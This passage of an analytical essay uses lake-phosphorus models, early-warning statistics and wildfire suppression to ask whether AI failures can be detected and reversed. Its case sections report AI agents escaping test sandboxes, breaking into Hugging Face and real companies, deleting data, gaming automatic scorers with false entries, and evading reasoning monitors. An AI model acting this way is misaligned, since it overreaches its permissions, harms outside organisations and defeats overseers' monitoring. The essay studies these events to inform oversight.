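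The same lake loses resilience well before it tips. At an inflow of 0.05, the clear state is at 0.13 and the ridge at 0.58, so it takes a sudden addition of 0.45 to push the lake over. At an inflow of 0.07, the clear state is at 0.24 and the ridge at 0.40, so an addition of 0.16 is enough. The water is still far clearer than in the turbid state, but the lake has lost almost two thirds of its ecological resilience.

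This matters when people decide how much pollution to allow. Wagener calculated the best constant inflow for a planner who weighs farmers' gains against the harm to people who enjoy the lake. In an example with *b* = 0.52, it is about 0.072, just below the threshold. At that inflow a sudden addition of 0.11 would tip the lake, but Wagener's calculation doesn't include sudden additions. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock found that the best inflow is usually lower when the calculation includes variable weather, delays in policy and uncertainty about how the lake works.

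Now suppose *b* = 0.4. The clear lake tips sooner, when *a* passes about 0.042, and *x* rises to about 2.16. Even if people then stop the inflow, *x* falls only to 2. At *x* = 2, the lake loses 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the feedback returns 4/5 = 0.8, so the turbid state sustains itself. The ridge is at *x* = 0.5. If people remove phosphorus until *x* is below 0.5 and keep the inflow at zero, the lake then clears on its own. If an inflow of 0.02 continues, they have to bring *x* below about 0.41.

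### Irreversible by which lever, and for how long?

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock call a lake irreversible when cutting the phosphorus flowing into it is not enough to restore it. Managers can also dredge the sediment, treat it with aluminium sulphate so that it holds its phosphorus, pump oxygen into the deep water, or flush the lake faster.

Some of these measures move a lake from one class to another. Gromov and Upmann show how *b* combines four physical quantities:

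*b* = (*s* + *h*) × *m*/*r*,

where *s* is the rate at which phosphorus sinks, *h* the rate at which it flows out, *r* the fastest rate at which the sediment releases it, and *m* the phosphorus level at which release reaches half that rate. If a treatment reduces *r* by a quarter, *b* goes from 0.4 to about 0.53. The lake was irreversible and is now hysteretic, so cutting the inflow can work after all. The class therefore depends on the tools and money available as well as on the lake.

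Whether a change can be undone also depends on how long people are prepared to wait. The simple equation assumes that the sediment never runs out of phosphorus. *Time scale of resilience loss* (2019) instead uses a model that tracks phosphorus in the water and in the sediment separately. If nothing replaced the phosphorus in the water, sinking and outflow would halve it in about ten months. The phosphorus in the sediment is a slow variable, a quantity that changes gradually and determines how much shock the system can absorb. With no inflow, the model's total phosphorus can only fall, because some flows out and some is buried too deep to return, so a turbid lake must eventually clear. But at the model's rates, the sediment's phosphorus would take about 160 years to halve even with release at its maximum, so the lake would stay turbid for longer than a human lifetime.

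Real lakes vary just as widely. Sewage turned Lake Washington, beside Seattle, green in the 1950s. Engineers began diverting the sewage in 1963, and by 1967 they had diverted 99 per cent of it. The water improved noticeably within a year of the work's completion, and by 1975 people could see four metres down instead of one. Carpenter notes that lakes recover most easily if they are deep, if water passes through them quickly, or if they were polluted for only a few years and so built up little phosphorus in the mud.

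Shagawa Lake in Minnesota had received sewage from the town of Ely since the late 1800s. A treatment plant built in 1973 cut the inflow of phosphorus by more than 80 per cent. Models predicted that the water's average yearly phosphorus concentration would fall from 51 to 12 milligrams per cubic metre, but it fell only to 29, and the summer algal blooms were as bad as before. Meyers, in *Lake eutrophication, Shagawa Lake, Minnesota, USA*, attributes this to phosphorus in the sediment, a variable that changes slowly. By 1991, enough water had flowed through to fill the lake 24 times, but the lake had not recovered, though Carpenter thought the phosphorus in the sediment might eventually run down.

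Most lakes do better than Shagawa. Schindler's *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* (2012) cites a review of 35 lakes where people had reduced the inflow of phosphorus. Most reached a new steady state within 10 to 15 years, and phosphorus released from the sediment seemed to be the main cause of the delay. *Retention and Internal Loading of Phosphorus in Shallow, Eutrophic Lakes* (Sondergaard, Jensen and Jeppesen, 2001) says that recovery may take decades where a lot of phosphorus has accumulated in the sediment.

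The longest estimate of recovery time comes from Carpenter's model of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where decades of fertiliser and manure have enriched the surrounding farm soil with phosphorus. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* (2005), recovery may take a thousand years even in the best circumstances, because the soil would keep leaking phosphorus into the lake for centuries after farmers stopped adding any. Carpenter thought that substantial changes in soil management, above all less erosion, could still make the damage reversible.

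A slow recovery can look like no recovery. In 2024 Hanson led a team that used four decades of data to simulate what drastic cuts in phosphorus would do to Lake Mendota. Hanson told the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2024) that "resistance to improvement" can be a step towards recovery. People who watch a lake for five years after a cut may be unable to tell whether it is recovering slowly or not recovering. They could give up on a measure that was working, or wait for decades when they should have been dredging.

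### Crossing a threshold briefly

A system can sometimes cross a threshold and come back, because the shift to a new state takes time. In the lake with *b* = 0.52 and an inflow of 0.05, for example, a wet period might raise the inflow to 0.10, above the threshold of 0.074. Phosphorus (*x*) then climbs from 0.13, but the lake can still recover until *x* passes the ridge at 0.58, which takes about 13.5 units of the model's time. If the wet period ends after 10 units, *x* has reached only about 0.44 and the water clears again. If it ends after 20, *x* is above 1, and the lake becomes permanently turbid at the same inflow that used to keep it clear. If the wet period raises the inflow to 0.20 instead, *x* reaches the ridge in about 3.4 units.

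Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, apply the same reasoning to global warming. They use a rule for overshoots that rise and fall symmetrically. A system escapes the shift if

*χ* < 16*τ*²/*t*²,

where *t* is the time spent beyond the threshold and *τ* is how long the system takes to recover from a small disturbance. *χ* is the peak of the overshoot divided by the distance between the threshold and the level at which conditions finally settle. If a system has a *τ* of ten years and the overshoot peaks at a quarter of that distance, it can spend up to 80 years beyond the threshold. With a *τ* of one year, it has only eight. Halving the time spent over the threshold allows a peak four times as high.

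One example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. The simulations used an assumed threshold of 4°C of warming. In one, temperatures exceeded the threshold by only 1°C but took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C of warming, and the circulation collapsed. In another, temperatures exceeded it by 2°C but settled within 1,150 years, and the circulation weakened and then recovered. Ice caps also allow overshoots lasting centuries. The Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon respond much faster, so they allow overshoots of only decades or even a few years.

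Ritchie and colleagues used very simple models, assumed where the thresholds lie, and treated each system separately, although a shift in one could trigger one in another. They also note that the real point of no return depends on how fast people can reverse the warming, and that technology may not allow the fastest reversals. In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), Lade, a resilience researcher, worried that readers would wrongly conclude that climate action could wait a century. Cox, one of Ritchie's co-authors, concluded nearly the opposite, that it is always worth trying to slow and reverse the warming.

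This result supports both sides of the AI dispute. A fast response may still save a system that has passed a danger point, which favors recovery, but the chance is small when a failure develops quickly, which favors prevention. If institutions need months to act, they can reverse a failure that takes years to take hold, but not one that takes days.

### How common are thresholds?

The lake equation produces thresholds because it contains a strong feedback. Whether many real ecosystems behave this way is a matter of dispute. Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020), in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*, collected 36 meta-analyses, each of which pools many studies of one kind of pressure, such as warming, fertiliser or fishing. Together they contained 4,601 measured effects, to which Hillebrand and colleagues applied three tests:

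| Test | Expected if there are thresholds | Meta-analyses that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response change as pressure increases? | Yes, but also if change is gradual | 23 of 36 |
| Does the spread of responses change with pressure? | Yes, it widens where systems start to tip | 8 of 36 |
| Do responses fall into two separate clusters? | Yes, if systems have two regimes | 0 of 36 |

Of the eight that passed the test of spread, only three showed a pattern consistent with a new kind of response above some threshold. Effects usually grew gradually and varied a great deal. Even the weakest pressures sometimes produced very large effects, and Hillebrand and colleagues argue that people who expect thresholds will underestimate this danger.

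Hillebrand and colleagues also ran their tests on simulated data that did contain thresholds. Fairly small amounts of random variation were enough to hide them, so the negative result does not mean that thresholds are absent. Lade, Wang-Erlandsson and colleagues (2021) stress this point in a reply, *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces*. If every lake tips at a different inflow, pooling the lakes produces a smooth curve even though each lake changes abruptly. They cite extensive evidence of thresholds in particular ecosystems. They also argue that merely knowing a threshold exists can help, because in experiments people who knew of one used a shared resource more carefully. Hillebrand and colleagues had already doubted that the concept is of much use to managers who cannot find the threshold until they have crossed it.

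Even shallow lakes, the standard example of a system with two regimes, are now in doubt as an example. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, studied 902 lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They reasoned that if lakes have two regimes, averaging each lake's data over several years should remove noise and separate the lakes into a clear group and a turbid one. Instead, averaging moved the lakes closer to a single straight line relating algae to phosphorus. Among the 99 lakes with the longest records, phosphorus explained about 70 per cent of the variation in algae in single years and 83 per cent in five-year averages.

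This is strong evidence against the idea that a shallow lake with a given amount of phosphorus can be either clear or full of algae. It has less bearing on the equation above, which concerns how much phosphorus stays in the water at a given inflow. In Carpenter's version of the model, algae follow phosphorus, which is what Davidson and colleagues found. They did not compare phosphorus with inflow, and Shagawa did not respond when its phosphorus inflow was cut by more than 80 per cent, which is evidence that phosphorus in the water does not always follow inflow. But sediment that takes a long time to run out of phosphorus could explain Shagawa without a second stable regime.

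Proving a true regime shift takes a lot of data. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes* (2024) lists the usual criteria: an abrupt change, a small change in outside conditions that triggers it, a feedback that drives it, two clusters of states, and hysteresis. The study found that Lake Sanabria met some of them, but testing for hysteresis would need a longer record with more swings between wet and dry years.

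AI strategy should allow for the possibility of thresholds without assuming there is one. A planner who watches only for a point of no return may overlook harm that accumulates without one. A gradual failure may still be very slow to undo, as in Lake Mendota, and the people living through it would have little reason to care whether it had crossed a threshold.

### What the symbols could mean in an AI failure

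Imagine an AI agent that copies itself from one computer to another and disrupts the services that run on them. The lake's quantities then have rough counterparts:

| Quantity | In the lake | In the AI failure | Could defenders measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | Phosphorus in the water | Computers running the agent | Partly, unless the agent hides |
| *a* | Inflow from the land | New copies that attackers release | Partly, from reported break-ins |
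| *b* | Rate of loss | Rate at which defenders remove copies | For ordinary malware; no clear counterpart for an agent that resists |
| *x*²/(1 + *x*²) | Release from sediment | New copies that existing copies make | No clear counterpart before an outbreak |
| Slow variable | Phosphorus in sediment or soil | Unrepaired flaws, and lost skill at working without computers | Flaws partly; no standard unit for skill |

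The class depends on how large *b* is relative to the strength of the feedback, and defenders are least able to measure these two quantities in advance. It does not depend on *x* and *a*, which are the easiest to count. Suppose defenders learn that the agent is on ten thousand computers and that police have arrested the attackers, so that *a* is zero. They still could not tell whether the outbreak will die out. It will if *b* is above 0.5, but it may continue indefinitely if *b* is 0.4.

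Phosphorus also has no aims, whereas a capable agent could use the computers it already controls to obstruct the people removing it. In the lake, the removal rate *b* stays the same however much phosphorus there is. If the agent's obstruction lowered *b* from 0.52 to 0.4 as it spread, the failure would change from hysteretic to irreversible, and defenders might still be relying on an estimate of *b* from the first day. They would then need a way to stop the agent that it could not obstruct, such as cutting the power, and they would have to prepare it beforehand.

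Carpenter could estimate these quantities for lakes because there are many lakes to compare. In the final chapter of the book, *Understanding, Predicting, and Managing Regime Shifts in Lakes*, Carpenter says it is extremely difficult to learn to predict a regime shift in a single ecosystem without causing one. Carpenter advises experimenting on a few lakes, where people can contain and reverse the damage, and keeping the rest well away from their thresholds. Similarly, a health service can switch off one hospital's scheduling system for a day, see how long the staff take to restore service, and use the result in its other hospitals. Nobody can run that test on a whole society, so for failures on that scale we can follow only Carpenter's advice to keep away from the threshold, and we may not know where it is.

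## Can failures be detected in time to turn back?

People can undo a failure only if they act before it has gone too far. Whether they manage it depends on three lengths of time:

- ***D*, for detection:** from the start of the failure until someone who can stop it knows that it needs stopping.
- ***A*, for action:** from then until their measures take effect.
- ***T*, for threshold:** from the start of the failure until it passes the threshold beyond which those measures no longer work.

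Recovery is possible only if

*D* + *A* < *T*.

Some systems can cross a threshold briefly and still return. For them, *T* runs until the last moment when a reversal would work. *D* does not end when an alarm sounds. If the person on duty decides the alarm doesn't matter, the failure continues and *D* keeps growing.

When a hospital's AI scheduler fails, staff might notice within an hour, switch it off in a minute, and have most of a day before delays seriously harm anyone. An AI agent that spreads from network to network might leave network defenders only a few hours, and they could spend all that time working out what was happening.

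Ecologists have looked for early-warning indicators, which are statistics that may show a system is nearing a threshold before it shifts. If an indicator works, people can act before the failure starts.

### Why systems slow down near a threshold

Storms, hot spells and hatching insects push a lake away from its resting state, and feedbacks pull it back. Near a threshold, other feedbacks that push the lake further away almost cancel these, so it recovers more slowly. Ecologists call this slower recovery critical slowing down.

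A simple model shows how slowing down affects the statistics. Suppose that in each unit of time the lake keeps a fraction *ρ* of its distance from the resting state, and then a random shock of variance *σ*² moves it again. If the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, their variance *V* is the same after each step as before it:

*V* = *ρ*²*V* + *σ*², so *V* = *σ*²/(1 − *ρ*²).

The correlation between one measurement and the next, called autocorrelation, equals *ρ*. As the lake's recovery from disturbances slows, *ρ* approaches 1, so both autocorrelation and variance rise.

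The lake equation with *b* = 0.52, whose clear state disappears when the inflow passes about 0.074, gives these values if the shocks are small:

| Inflow *a* | Phosphorus at rest | Autocorrelation *ρ* | Variance, in multiples of *σ*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 2.4 |
| 0.070 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 5.7 |
| 0.073 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 14.7 |

Between the last two rows, phosphorus rises by only a fifth while the variance more than doubles. Someone who tracked only the average would see little reason to worry. But most of the increase in variance comes when the lake has almost reached the threshold, so even an accurate indicator can leave people little time to act.

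### Tests on whole lakes

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the theory by deliberately reorganising a lake's food web. Over three years, they gradually added predatory fish to Peter Lake, in the northern United States. They also monitored a neighbouring lake, which they left alone, to distinguish the effect of the predators from that of an unusual summer. Warning signals appeared in Peter Lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

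That experiment showed that a warning can come early, but nobody tried to act on it. Pace, Batt and colleagues (2017) acted on such warnings in *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings*. They gradually fertilised one lake to cause an algal bloom, fertilised a second without stopping, and left a third alone. When the first lake's indicators crossed limits set beforehand, they stopped fertilising it. Its algal pigments soon fell to about the level of the untouched lake, while the lake they kept fertilising had a large bloom.

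This is the best evidence that people can use a warning to turn an ecosystem back, but the conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The researchers were causing the problem themselves, so they could end it at once and *A* was close to zero. They had agreed on the limits in advance, so nobody had to argue about whether the signal was serious. They measured both lakes often and had a third for comparison. A town that has to rebuild its sewage works has none of these advantages. Pace and colleagues thought it safer to keep excess nutrients out of lakes than to wait for a warning and react.

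### When the cause is slow to change

Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning Back from the Brink*, asked how long managers can wait to act and still avert a regime shift. They used a computer model of a lake fishery, based on whole-lake experiments. Lade and Gross (2012), in *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, describe the modelled lake as having two regimes, one with many predatory fish and few plankton-eating fish, and the other with the reverse. If people catch too many of the predators, the lake shifts from the first regime to the second.

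In the model, angling or building along the shore could cause the shift. Managers can cut angling quickly, so they could wait until a shift caused by it was under way and still avert it. Building destroys habitat that takes a long time to restore, so they had to act well before the shift. Large increases in the indicators came only once the shift had begun, which was often too late to avert it.

How early a town must act to protect a lake depends on how quickly its remedy works. Suppose that builders clear 1 per cent of the shoreline each year, and that new planning rules would slow the clearing evenly until it stopped after 20 years. Builders would clear another 10 per cent before they stopped, so the town has to introduce the rules at least ten years before the clearing would otherwise reach the threshold. If the cause is angling and wardens can close the lake within a week, they can wait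 until about a week before the threshold.

Biggs and colleagues wanted researchers to define critical levels for the indicators rather than just look for an upward trend, and they wanted policy processes that let society respond faster. For AI, too, the time needed to act varies greatly. A company can end a test of a model in minutes if it has prepared a way to do so, but a country cannot withdraw AI from its hospitals and banks so quickly. A week's notice would hardly help the country, though it would be ample for ending the test.

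### False alarms and missed shifts

In a real lake, people usually have one record and no control. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, asked how often the indicators would mislead them. Variance can rise for reasons unrelated to a threshold, and some systems shift without any rise in variance. A shift can also arrive without the usual warning in at least three ways:

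- A large outside shock, such as a sudden jump in fishing, pushes the system over.
- A run of chance fluctuations carries it over.
- The underlying pressure changes too fast to leave a gradual trend in the data.

To measure the error rates, Boettiger and Hastings fitted two models to each of three data sets. In one model the system was stable, and in the other it was drifting towards a threshold. They then simulated 500 records from each fitted model and checked how well different methods could tell the two groups apart. Common indicators often had severe error rates, even under favourable assumptions. Comparing the two models directly worked better, but even with that method, managers can miss fewer shifts only by accepting more false alarms.

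Boettiger and Hastings also criticised how other researchers had tested the indicators. Most had chosen systems they knew were heading for a shift, so their tests provided little evidence of how often an indicator gives a false alarm in a stable system.

The third way a system can shift without warning is especially relevant to AI. When a company replaces one model with a much more capable one, the pressure on its safeguards rises suddenly, and months of stable statistics from the old model are weak evidence about the new one. There is also no established measure that, like the variance in the lake, would show that a society is nearing an irreversible AI failure. In practice, detection has meant noticing that an AI system is already doing something it should not, and several cases from 2026 show how long that can take.

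### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with computer tools and little supervision. OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards in order to see their full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gives the main dates in its technical report on the incident:

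| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another on an internal server, then reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | OpenAI staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken control of it, rebuilt it and restarted the tests |
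| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and ended the attack |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | OpenAI investigated a new alert, found the link to Hugging Face, began containment and told the public |

OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role on 20 July. That was nine days after they had entered Hugging Face's systems, twelve days after they had reached the internet for the second time, and nearly eight weeks after they had first reached it in May. The agents had needed under 13 hours to go from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

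Hugging Face was much quicker than OpenAI. The Record reports that on 16 July Hugging Face announced it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose agent it was. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, in Tom's Hardware, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face had therefore stopped the attack about a week before OpenAI, the agent's developer, knew of its own part in it. The day after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

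This is a success for recovery, though two days is still longer than 13 hours. By the end, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They did no worse partly because they were mainly trying to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found in about 1,300 records of the agents' work. About 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Agents that wanted to destroy Hugging Face's data, or to stay in its systems for good, could have done far more harm in two days.

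### Signals that nobody acted on

OpenAI had signals well before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff correctly traced it to the test and to the agents' message board, but advised that nobody needed to stop the test. The monitoring tool had worked, but *D* continued because the people who read the alert did not treat it as a reason to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

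Some of the warnings came from people. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed top executives, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. Better indicators would not have shortened *D* in this case, because the company already had a warning and kept to its schedule.

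The first repair also failed. On 5 and 6 July staff took the damaged server offline, rebuilt it, fixed the flaw they had found and reported it to the server software's developer. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had used a different flaw to get back on the internet and had set up a new message board. OpenAI says the agents that rebuilt the board came from a model it had trained while the first board existed. Wiping the server removed the old messages but did not change the model, just as reducing the sewage that flows into a lake does not remove the phosphorus already in the mud.

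Training may have made this worse. Axios reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their environment for weaknesses when their proper tools were missing or broken. Sometimes they received a reward for it, which can reinforce the behaviour. If it did, part of the failure had been building for weeks in the training process, which nobody would have inspected after a server outage.

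The second repair went much further. Within hours on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and closed 311 file stores the agents had used for messages. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials OpenAI found. OpenAI rebuilt the affected systems, shut down the research model's workloads by 23 July, and ended all training and use of the model on 25 July. It found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July, so even a company that controlled every copy needed more than a week to be sure it had found them all.

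OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some for its next flagship model, Astra. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

The biggest change for the timing condition is that staff should now pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show that the alert is false. In June, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The aim is now for automated monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and the staff called in for a severe alert have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. *D* and *A* together would then be about an hour, much shorter than the 13 hours the agents needed. Under this rule, staff will sometimes halt harmless work.

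OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have called in the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company tested the monitoring on an incident whose course it already knew, much as researchers tested indicators on lakes they knew would tip. The test doesn't show how many false alarms the system would raise in an ordinary month, or whether staff under pressure to release a model would keep obeying the rule. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with several automated layers backed by human responders, which the company tests on simulated attacks as well as recorded incidents.

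### Incidents that came to light months later

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, another leading developer, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation during an exercise that should have had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the test environments had left them connected to the internet. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before the review. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and could reach two of the three, neither of which had noticed anything.

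The review had missed some records. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. These four do not include an incident that AISI reported from its own testing.

Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the incidents developed in different ways:

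- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's automatic security removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had installed it.
- **An internal research model** broke into an unrelated company's application, realised that the company was real, and stopped.
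- **The early version of Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

Anthropic's staff did not stop any of these attacks while they were in progress. The damage stayed limited because a registry had good automatic defences, one model stopped by itself, and all of the models kept to their narrow assigned exercise. The one model's stopping may have been luck, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran that incident from various points.

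The harm was not fully reversible, either. A company may be able to restore deleted records from a backup, but it cannot undo the copying of its users' data.

Anthropic's figures also show why such events are hard to catch as they happen. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless runs, staff would have to review about 141 false alarms to find at most six real ones. After dismissing dozens of false alarms, they may well dismiss a real one too. Before the incidents, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on coding work rather than research tests, and Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of test records afterwards.

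Understanding the incidents took longer than finding them. In July, Anthropic thought they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had every reason to think they were in a simulation. By September, after more analysis, it had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they pursued their task recklessly. Making the evidence clearer hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The diagnosis matters for recovery because it determines the repair. Disconnecting the test environments would have been enough if the July account had been complete, but a fault in the model also calls for changes in training.

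Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to cut their environments off from the internet by default and to check this before every test. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models still took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

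### Failures that leave no record

These cases support recovery as a strategy for harms of this size. Every known attack ended, the number of victims was small, and both developers changed their practices within weeks. One company's disclosure also led another to find incidents it would otherwise have missed. But the developers' own detection was too slow in every case. If the agents had been trying to do lasting damage, *T* would have been much shorter and *D* the same.

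The record also contains only the incidents that somebody detected. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic first stage to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show how sensitive the search was. A search that catches three quarters of such incidents would still find all four about one time in three, and one that catches half would do so one time in sixteen. The people who designed the search also knew beforehand what the four incidents looked like.

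This bias affects some failures more than others. If an AI system shut down a country's electricity for a week, everyone would know, whether or not anyone had been monitoring the system. The lack of any recorded case is therefore good evidence that this has not happened. The same inference is much weaker for slow or hidden failures. Anthropic, for example, had the transcript of the January incident in its files for seven months.

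An AI system may also be able to hide its warning signs, which a lake cannot do. As a lake nears its threshold, its feedbacks weaken, so it recovers more slowly from disturbances and its condition fluctuates more. An AI system's warning signs are its own actions and words. If it can tell what its monitors look for, it may be able to avoid showing those signs, and the worse its aims are, the more reason it has to do so.

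So far the evidence of deliberate hiding is limited. METR and Redwood Research found false entries by agents in more than 7 per cent of the records they examined. The ones they saw were easy to notice and mostly aimed at fooling the automatic scorer. Greenblatt reports that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The inquiry covered only one week in July and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude never tried to conceal what it had done.

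Other findings are less comforting. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its incident, the model was more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation. The model may not have intended to mislead the monitor, since it at least wrote as if it believed this itself.

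These monitors may also become less useful as models change. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that, by OpenAI's own tests, the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Developers can compensate by monitoring a model's actions or internal activity. But the case for recovery assumes that *D* can be made short, and one of the main ways of shortening it is getting weaker for the most capable systems.

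If the AI system hides during a failure, *D* depends partly on the system itself, so a planner cannot count on keeping it short. The planner can still shorten *A*, with a means of stopping the system that the system cannot obstruct, and lengthen *T*, by using isolation to limit what the system can reach before anyone notices. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, which is an argument for cheap and careful prevention. OpenAI also intended its environment to be isolated, but its agents got out through a flaw that nobody knew about. Hugging Face's defenders then had to stop the agents without knowing where they came from.

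## Do small failures make a society better at surviving large ones?

The 2026 incidents harmed few people, yet OpenAI and Anthropic changed their practices within weeks. If small failures often prompt repairs like these, a society that prevented every small failure might be less ready for a large one. Ecologists have long made a similar argument about forests. Holling, for example, argued that budworm outbreaks helped the forest as a whole persist.

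Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, warned that managers who suppress a system's natural variation also reduce its resilience, so a later shock can cause a crisis. They thought early success makes this worse, because an agency that seems to have a problem under control stops its research and monitoring and concentrates on controlling it more efficiently. Meanwhile, people come to depend on the control, demand more of it, and ignore the underlying ecological change. Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule" is that managers should keep the kinds and ranges of natural variation that make a system resilient.

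Cox (2016), in *The pathology of command and control*, sets out the steps of the theory, drawing on Holling and Meffe and two other works. One of the two, by James Scott, describes German foresters who planted a single species of conifer for timber. Birds lost the hollow trees they had nested in, so the foresters put up nesting boxes. The foresters also raised ant colonies and moved them into the woods, where schoolchildren tended them. These measures treated the symptoms but not the cause, which was the lack of variety among the trees. Cox also warns against concluding that less control is always better. Without any control, people may exhaust a shared resource, and local communities and private firms can get stuck treating symptoms just as central agencies do.

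### Putting out small fires

Small wildfires can help a forest survive larger ones. In dry pine forests, a mild fire burns dead wood and small trees but leaves the large, thick-barked trees alive. If crews put the fire out, the fuel remains and feeds a later one. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, call this the suppression paradox. They distinguish it from the suppression bias, which arises because crews can easily put out mild fires but cannot stop the most intense ones, so the fires that escape tend to be severe.

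Suppose 90 mild fires and 10 severe ones start in a year, and crews put out 80 of the mild fires and 2 of the severe ones. Of the 18 fires left, 8 are severe, so the severe share rises from 10% to about 44% even though the number of severe fires falls. This bias changes the mix immediately, while the paradox works through fuel that builds up over years and can make severe fires more common.

To measure the bias, Kreider and colleagues simulated thousands of fires under identical conditions and varied only the policy. When crews suppressed as much as they could, the share of each fire that burned severely was on average more than twice as high as without suppression. The largest 1 per cent of fires accounted for 91 per cent of the burned area, compared with 4 per cent without suppression. Suppression did reduce the total area burned, but that area then grew faster as conditions worsened:

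| Policy | Years for burned area to double as the climate dries | Years for burned area to double as fuel builds up |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 39 | 94 |
| Suppress as much as possible | 14 | 19 |
| Suppress intense fires more heavily than mild ones | 44 | 133 |

The last policy resembles a strategy of preventing irreversible AI failures first. But a fire crew can watch the flames and check the weather forecast before letting a fire burn, and nobody can yet judge an AI failure as reliably.

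If an AI developer fixes every minor fault, most of the remaining failures will be serious, but that doesn't mean the fixes caused them. To show that they did, one would have to find something that builds up when minor failures stop, as fuel does in a forest when small fires are put out.

### Where the fire evidence is disputed

The newest evidence that fuel builds up in this way comes from the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico. In *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries*, Wion, Stevens and colleagues (2026) used scars that mild fires had left in the rings of surviving trees at 110 sites to date past fires. Between 1508 and 1899, large fires came about every three years and never more than twelve years apart. The next 78 years passed without a significant fire, because people put fires out, livestock ate the grass that carried the flames,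 and settlers and the government ended burning by Indigenous people. Since 1995, severe fires have destroyed the forest on about a quarter of the 240,000-hectare landscape.

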